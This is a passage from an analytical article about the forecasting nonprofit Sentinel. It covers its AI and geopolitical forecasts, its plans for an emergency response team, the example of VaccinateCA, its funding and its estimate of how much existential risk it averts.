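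The forecasters seem to have underestimated Anthropic. In December 2025 they gave Google a 42% chance of leading Epoch AI's index at the end of 2026, OpenAI 35% and Anthropic 8%, although one forecaster gave Anthropic 30%. By November 2026, Anthropic's best public model was roughly level with OpenAI's on the index. On 1 June, after Anthropic's valuation had passed OpenAI's, the forecasters estimated a 35% chance that it would be at least 50% higher a year later.

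The UK's AI Security Institute had found GPT-5.5 about as capable as Mythos on its cybersecurity tests, but OpenAI had already released it to everyone. Sentinel's forecast about GPT-5.5 doesn't count OpenAI retiring it in favor of a better model. The forecasters' estimates ranged only from 5% to 8%, presumably because a company rarely withdraws a popular product over what some customers do with it.

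### The United States and China

In September 2025, a White House official told the UN Security Council that the US rejected all efforts to put AI under global governance. That week, Sentinel's forecasters gave a 1.3% chance that the US and China would agree on AI regulations by the end of 2026 (*NATO may shoot down Russian jets next time, US gov may shutdown*, 2025). They thought an agreement would require a warning on the scale of the September 11 attacks, and that even then new rules would take time to draft and accept.

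By the following May, the US and Chinese governments were considering regular talks about autonomous weapons, loss of control and misuse by non-state groups, according to OECD's *US-China Consider Formal AI Talks to Prevent Military and Economic Crises* (2026). After Trump and Xi then met in Beijing, Trump said they had discussed "working together" on AI guardrails, X-Risk Daily reported, though the details were still under discussion.

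On 18 May, the forecasters gave a 21% chance (15% to 35%) that the two countries would publicly announce a bilateral AI arrangement before 2027. For an arrangement to count, both governments had to "state or clearly imply" mutual expectations, commitments, rules or norms. The forecasters also gave an 8.7% chance (5% to 15%) that the US would publicly support moving toward an international AI body that included China and had a role like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

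The 1.3% and 21% forecasts are for differently worded questions, and the change in wording could account for most of the difference. A joint statement that neither side should let AI launch nuclear weapons might be enough for the May question, but few people would call it an agreement on regulations. The 8.7% forecast is for American support alone for a body, which could come years before the body existed, if it ever did. The forecasters had probably also become somewhat more hopeful, since the two presidents were now discussing the subject. All three questions close at the end of December 2026.

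### Robots and drones

Sentinel also follows the use of AI in war. In April 2026, President Zelensky said that Ukrainian robots had captured a Russian position without soldiers or losses. Sempere called this a first in warfare, as far as the team knew, because armies had always needed infantry to take and hold ground. He expected the ability to spread to more countries and possibly to non-state groups. Zelensky's claim comes from one side in the war, and holding the position would be harder than capturing it.

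In December 2025, Sentinel gave a 21% chance that someone would report the use of a humanoid robot in combat by the end of 2026. It also gave an 8.6% chance that a drone attack would kill more than 10 people in an advanced economy in 2026 and, if one did, a 16% chance that such an attack would kill more than 100. Together, these forecasts imply about a 1.4% chance of an attack that kills more than 100 people.

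### The forecasters' own views on AI

Sempere was publicly sceptical about some of the arguments for AI risk before he founded Sentinel. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, an essay from January 2023, he objected to very high estimates of the chance that AI would destroy humanity. He distrusted long chains of reasoning built on imprecise concepts. He also suspected a selection effect, in which people who find the arguments convincing spend years improving and spreading them, while people who find them unconvincing leave. He still thought the risk was important.

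Sentinel's later position is compatible with thinking that doom is far from certain. In its September 2025 brief, Sentinel called the risk of losing control of AI "worrisome" and said major countries should agree on which uses and behaviours of AI are acceptable. It also criticised American officials for opposing cooperation.

Tolga Bilge's job at the campaign group ControlAI is a more direct reason to check for bias. The team's claimed political balance doesn't help much here, since concern about AI doesn't follow party lines. The US-China forecasts are somewhat reassuring because, despite Bilge's campaign for a treaty, no individual estimate of an agreement in September 2025 was higher than 2%. Another forecaster said that a bill to halt the construction of AI data centres had "less than a zero percent chance" of passing.

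A campaigner could have more influence over which stories the team covers. When the April 2026 brief reported that Trump favoured government safeguards and a kill switch for some AI agents, it linked to a post by ControlAI. The post was a reasonable source because it was about a real interview with Trump. But it would help readers who rely on the brief for news to know that one of its forecasters works for ControlAI.

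## What could Sentinel do in an emergency, and who pays for it?

In Sentinel's original design, the foresight team raises an alarm when it thinks a catastrophe has become likely enough, and the emergency response team acts on it. The response team consists of reservists, volunteers who drop their normal work when the alarm comes. Under the plan in the 2024 funding memo, if some organisation already has the right skills and equipment, the reservists contact people inside it so that it starts work sooner. If no such organisation exists or is willing to act, they do as much of the job as they can until someone more capable takes over. The founders thought this second role was more important.

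In an emergency, Sentinel could build a website, collect information in person, counter a cyberattack or carry out a plan that another group has prepared. *Emergency response team*, Sentinel's web page for possible recruits, gives the example of ALLFED, a nonprofit that studies how to feed people after a disaster destroys harvests. ALLFED has preliminary plans for turning wood into food if something blocks out most of the sunlight. The page also gives the example of a team that could have put people on planes out of Ukraine in early 2022, before the draft began.

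Sentinel wanted "capable strays", able people without a conventional job who could change focus quickly and perhaps travel at short notice. A programmer at Google might be just as able but would find it harder to leave work for a month. By August 2024 the team had ten members, including the two founders and one person who mainly advised. The smallest budget in the memo would have paid for recruiting 20 reservists, with expertise ranging from medicine to nuclear weapons.

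### The case for a standing team

Leech, who joined Sentinel's reservists, had set out the reasoning with Kulveit in 2022. They argue that it is hard to know years before a crisis whether an action will help or do harm, and easier once the crisis has started. Governments also spend far more during a crisis and consider policies they would have dismissed a few months earlier. Some of those policies last. Airline passengers, for example, were still taking off their shoes at security many years after a man tried to blow up a plane with explosives hidden in his.

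Their best evidence is their own experience with Epidemic Forecasting, the COVID-19 project. It most lacked project managers who also understood research. They say it worked only because its core members already knew one another, and that it would have worked much better if they had trained together beforehand. So they proposed exercises of 7 to 14 days every year, and a clearly specified, fairly low risk threshold for the team to start work. This evidence comes from one project, judged by people who ran it, but it bears directly on whether to form a team before an emergency.

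Leech and Kulveit saw little point in responding to regional natural disasters, because experienced organisations already do. When a reader asked about nuclear war, Leech replied that great-power conflict seemed "unusually hard to influence from the outside with mere research and data". That is awkward for Sentinel, because its forecasters spend much of their time on such conflicts.

### Should Sentinel only forecast?

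Early sceptics told the founders to stick to forecasting and leave the response to others. Sempere and Sur replied that reservists who work alongside the forecasters can start sooner, and that even a one-day head start could save many lives. They also think professional emergency workers, who are used to volcanoes and earthquakes, may be too sceptical of speculative risks. A team attached to the forecasters can also recruit people with the right skills as a particular danger grows.

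Speed is a weaker reason for Sentinel to have its own responders than it seems, because a phone call can warn a health ministry in minutes. Responders would save time only if nobody there would act on the warning. Joel Becker, the early donor who worried about that, was working on a project called Dendritic that planned to combine monitoring, alarms and response for biological threats. In his comment on Manifund, he compares it to the security operations centres that protect companies from hackers. But the staff of such a centre can unplug an infected computer because they work for the company that owns it, and Sentinel's reservists would have no such authority.

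The recruitment argument is better, but Sentinel doesn't seem to have acted on it. Seven of the nine people on its response team in July 2026 were also on the 2024 list, although AI-assisted hacking and war in the Gulf had become much more pressing in the meantime.

To show what private citizens could do, the founders described a crisis in which someone uses highly persuasive AI on a large scale for the first time. Their examples include frightening a city into evacuating as a distraction, pushing political messages through AI girlfriends and boyfriends, and convincing people that NATO had failed to respond to an attack that never happened. They note that in spring 2020 a rumour that the state would seal off Manhattan spread without such AI.

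In this scenario the foresight team notices small trials of the technology and alerts the reservists. The AI experts among them judge whether software could recognise the messages. If it could, the team pays engineers to build it and offers it free online. Other reservists try to trace the source by checking server locations and comparing the text with the output of known models. Once the campaign is under way, volunteers collect the arguments it uses and look for facts that refute them.

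Much of this depends on recognising AI-written text, which is difficult. OpenAI withdrew its detector in 2023 because it wasn't accurate enough. So many people now write with AI that its use is weak evidence of manipulation. Sentinel also can't see which accounts are producing the messages, as AI companies can. Collecting the arguments and publishing answers seems more realistic for a few dozen volunteers. The founders concede that any scenario they can describe is, by definition, easier to imagine than the ones that worry them most.

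### VaccinateCA as a model

The founders' favourite example of a small group outperforming a government is VaccinateCA. Its chief executive, Patrick McKenzie, describes how it began in *The story of VaccinateCA* (Works in Progress, 2022). In mid-January 2021, California reported that it had used only 27% of the COVID-19 vaccine doses delivered to it, while residents were phoning dozens of clinics to find a dose. McKenzie, who lived in Japan, suggested on Twitter that someone build a website listing where the vaccine was available, and offered to pay for the servers. Karl Yang opened a chat server and invited friends. Over the first night and day, about 70 people joined, made about 125 calls and found 24 sites with vaccine.

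They soon found problems that nobody else was looking for. In San Bernardino County, a volunteer noticed that the county's booking website didn't list any Rite Aid pharmacies. All 13 had vaccine, but none had received an appointment. The county fixed the mistake within half an hour, which freed more than 500 doses. By March, Google was using VaccinateCA's data to direct Californians to about 5,000 sites. Before that, it had reliable information for 127. According to McKenzie's *Charities I've worked with*, about 500 volunteers eventually took part, along with about ten employees and a similar number of organisers.

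McKenzie estimates that giving 10,000 people a dose one day earlier, or 10,000 "dose-days", saved one life on average at that stage. He believes the work with Google alone gained many millions of dose-days. Ten million would have saved 1,000 lives. In *That time we accidentally created national healthcare infrastructure, with Dave Kasten*, an episode of his podcast Complex Systems, he puts the total at probably a few thousand lives, which would take tens of millions of dose-days. These figures are rough, and McKenzie ran the project himself. Where pharmacies would have used all their doses promptly anyway, better information changed who got vaccinated but not how many people did. Even so, cases like San Bernardino make it hard to doubt that the benefit was large for the money.

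VaccinateCA's example much less clearly supports having a standing team for unforeseen global threats. It had no reservists or forecasters, and it formed overnight, almost a year into the pandemic. This suggests that skilled volunteers may turn up without anyone recruiting them when a problem is visible and easy to explain. Sentinel's reservists would be most useful before a problem reaches that point, and VaccinateCA didn't exist that early in the pandemic.

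McKenzie's team also found no workable way to expand the model abroad. It relied on thousands of private pharmacies whose staff would answer questions from any caller, and on American protection for people who publish embarrassing facts. Some funders wanted a version in another country, but contacts there warned that the government would have a local team arrested and beaten if the team's work made the vaccine rollout look bad.

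VaccinateCA's experience supports having money and paperwork ready. McKenzie started with $20,000 of his own savings and raised about $1.2 million. Between the 8th day and the 160th, he spent around half his time on funders and the reporting they required. Some institutions trusted only registered charities, and even a fast-tracked application to the tax authorities for that status took just over three weeks. The project then had to lay off its staff two months earlier than planned because donors thought the problem was over. Sentinel is now a registered charity with cash in the bank, and an organization like that could have spared McKenzie much of this trouble.

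### The response team in practice

The reservists met over Iran's April 2024 attack on Israel but did not act. Months later, a commenter on Manifund who had considered being on standby for such a team asked to read Sentinel's operating procedures. Sur answered that there were no operational documents yet. The team had the forecasters' weekly minutes and a Slack workspace for raising an alarm and coordinating.

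Under its smallest 2024 budget, Sentinel also promised three reports on real interventions, at least on a small scale, but it doesn't appear to have published any. Sur and Sempere blamed a lack of money for the response team's lower priority in 2025. In *Forecasting global disasters*, written when applying for a grant, Sempere (2025) gave a slightly different reason, saying that Sentinel shifted toward forecasting and software essentially because of what funders wanted. Small donors had been divided over the response team. One gave mainly because of it, and JS Denain liked it because he thought people around him analyzed too much and acted too little, but Jaime Sevilla was more cautious.

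In their November 2025 appeal, Sur and Sempere proposed to rebuild the response arm for $425,000, a little over a quarter of the full budget they sought.

| Part of the plan | Cost | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Alert system | $130,000 to build and run for a year | Sends warnings by text, phone call, WhatsApp and other channels, and asks volunteers about their skills when they sign up |
| Head of emergency response | $150,000 a year | Writes plans for different crises, trains people and agrees terms with partners in advance |
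| Deployment fund | $100,000 | Keeps cash available within 24 hours for travel, protective equipment, genetic sequencing of a new pathogen or short-term contractors |
| Three drills | $45,000 | Test how quickly volunteers answer, decide and divide up the work during smaller events |

The alert system would replace the hand-picked reserve team, which the founders had come to see as too limited. Anyone could sign up, and in a crisis Sentinel could search the list for, say, a virologist who speaks Portuguese. Open sign-up is closer to how VaccinateCA recruited, but people can more easily join an open list and then forget about it. The deployment fund addresses McKenzie's hardest problem, but it is only a twelfth of what he raised.

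Sentinel hadn't funded any of the plan's four parts when it published the plan, and it doesn't appear to have announced funding for any since. In July 2026, Sentinel still said on its website that it might hire someone to lead emergency response.

A shortage of money doesn't fully explain this. Sentinel had been spending about $300,000 a year and held about $700,000 in November 2025. The three drills would have cost 6% of that $700,000. The founders had chosen to fund forecasting, software, leadership and distribution first, which may have been sensible, since those parts were working.

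### Who has paid for Sentinel

Sentinel raised its first $10,000 through Manifund, and by July 2024 it had received another $85,000 from a private donor and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants on behalf of wealthy donors. Sempere was hardly paying himself at that stage. He wondered whether he would rather run a small project that could last forever than a larger one that depended on a single funder's approval.

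In November 2024 he and Sur asked for more money, proposing annual budgets of $345,800, $544,700 or $851,500. (The items in the largest budget add up to $864,500.) Emergency response made up less than a fifth of each budget.

Sentinel's largest publicly named donor is Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $131,000 from him for Sentinel, to be paid through Epistea, a Czech nonprofit. Some of the July money may have been an advance on this grant. Six people on the fund's main panel recommended all but $1,000 of it. One of them was Scott Alexander, the blogger who had praised Samotsvety.

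Alexander also runs ACX Grants, which gave Sentinel $50,000 in 2025. The programme funded 42 of 654 applications, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025). Sempere evaluates forecasting proposals for the same programme, so an outside funder shared the cost of his grant. The two grants are therefore less independent endorsements than they might seem.

Gifts from readers have been smaller. The late-2024 Manifund appeal raised $42,384, according to Longterm Wiki, a site that compiles data on grants. Most of the appeal's gifts that appear on Sempere's Manifund profile are under $1,000, and the largest is $10,000.

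These sums total less than $320,000. Sentinel had about $700,000 in the bank in November 2025 after more than a year of spending, so most of its money must have come from donors it hasn't named. In his ACX application, Sempere wrote that a grant from the Future of Life Foundation was somewhat likely and that one from Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder, was possible. He compared applying to Open Philanthropy to having a tooth pulled. Neither funder appears to have announced a grant to Sentinel.

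Although the brief is free, 39 readers also pay for subscriptions, at an average of about $670 a year each, or $26,100 in total. To cover $300,000 a year at that price, Sentinel would need about 450 subscribers, roughly one in nine of the people who received the newsletter in late 2025. In the same application, Sempere named subscriptions and work for hedge funds as fallbacks if grants ran out. If those failed too, Sentinel would shut down or shrink a great deal. A reader later suggested betting on prediction markets, but Sempere thought doing it well would take too much of his time.

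The $1.6 million budget of November 2025 would have paid for a much larger organisation. Spending on forecasters would have risen from about $85,000 a year to $264,000, and Sentinel would have had three full-time engineers, at a cost of $360,000, instead of the equivalent of half of one. Sentinel doesn't appear to have published a budget for 2026. American charities have to make their tax returns public, so its filings should eventually show how much it raised and spent, though not necessarily who the donors were.

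### The impact estimate

Sur and Sempere estimate that a fully funded Sentinel would avert 3.5 basis points of existential risk, with a range from 0.4 to 11. That is a 0.035% chance of saving humanity from extinction or something comparable. At a cost of $1.6 million, each basis point would cost about $0.46 million.

They compare this with a benchmark in which donors have $20 billion to spend on preventing a 10% existential risk. Ten percent is 1,000 basis points, so the donors can spend $20 million per basis point. Sentinel would be about 44 times cheaper. Even at the bottom of the founders' range, it would cost $4 million per basis point, a fifth of the benchmark.

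The benchmark is easy to beat because it is an average. If every project met it and donors spent all the money, existential risk would fall to zero, which nobody expects. A donor can use the benchmark to see what the world can afford to pay to reduce that risk by a basis point, but not what the next million dollars would buy elsewhere. Other small projects may look just as cheap by their own estimates.

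The founders' appeal links to an interactive model, but the logic requires multiplying something like four numbers:

risk averted = total risk × share that gives public warning × chance that Sentinel's alarm reaches someone who can act and wouldn't otherwise have known in time × chance that their action prevents the catastrophe

These figures are illustrative, not Sentinel's. If the total risk is 10%, 35% of it comes with some warning, and each of the last two chances is 10%, the result is 0.1 × 0.35 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00035, or 3.5 basis points. If the chance that action succeeds is 1% instead, the cost rises to $4.6 million per basis point, still below the benchmark. If both of the last two chances are 1%, it rises to $46 million, which is above the benchmark.

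The result depends mostly on the last two numbers. People who study existential risk might disagree about the total risk by a factor of ten or so, but reasonable people could put Sentinel's chance of making the difference in a crisis anywhere from one in 100 to one in 100,000. With the illustrative figures for total risk and warning, Sentinel beats the benchmark if that chance is above about one in 4,400. Sentinel's accuracy on wars and outbreaks is a little evidence about whether it would raise the alarm. Almost nothing is known about whether anyone would then prevent the disaster, and the nearest thing to a test, in April 2024, ended without any action.

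The estimate also assumes full funding, including the $425,000 response plan that Sentinel hadn't paid for. Sur and Sempere say a big part of Sentinel's impact depends on what people do with a warning, so the estimate for today's Sentinel should be lower, possibly much lower. They call the figure a lower bound in one sense, because it leaves out benefits such as helping readers understand the news. But they also warn that it might be too optimistic because it is their own. A $15,000 drill would provide some evidence on the number they know least about.
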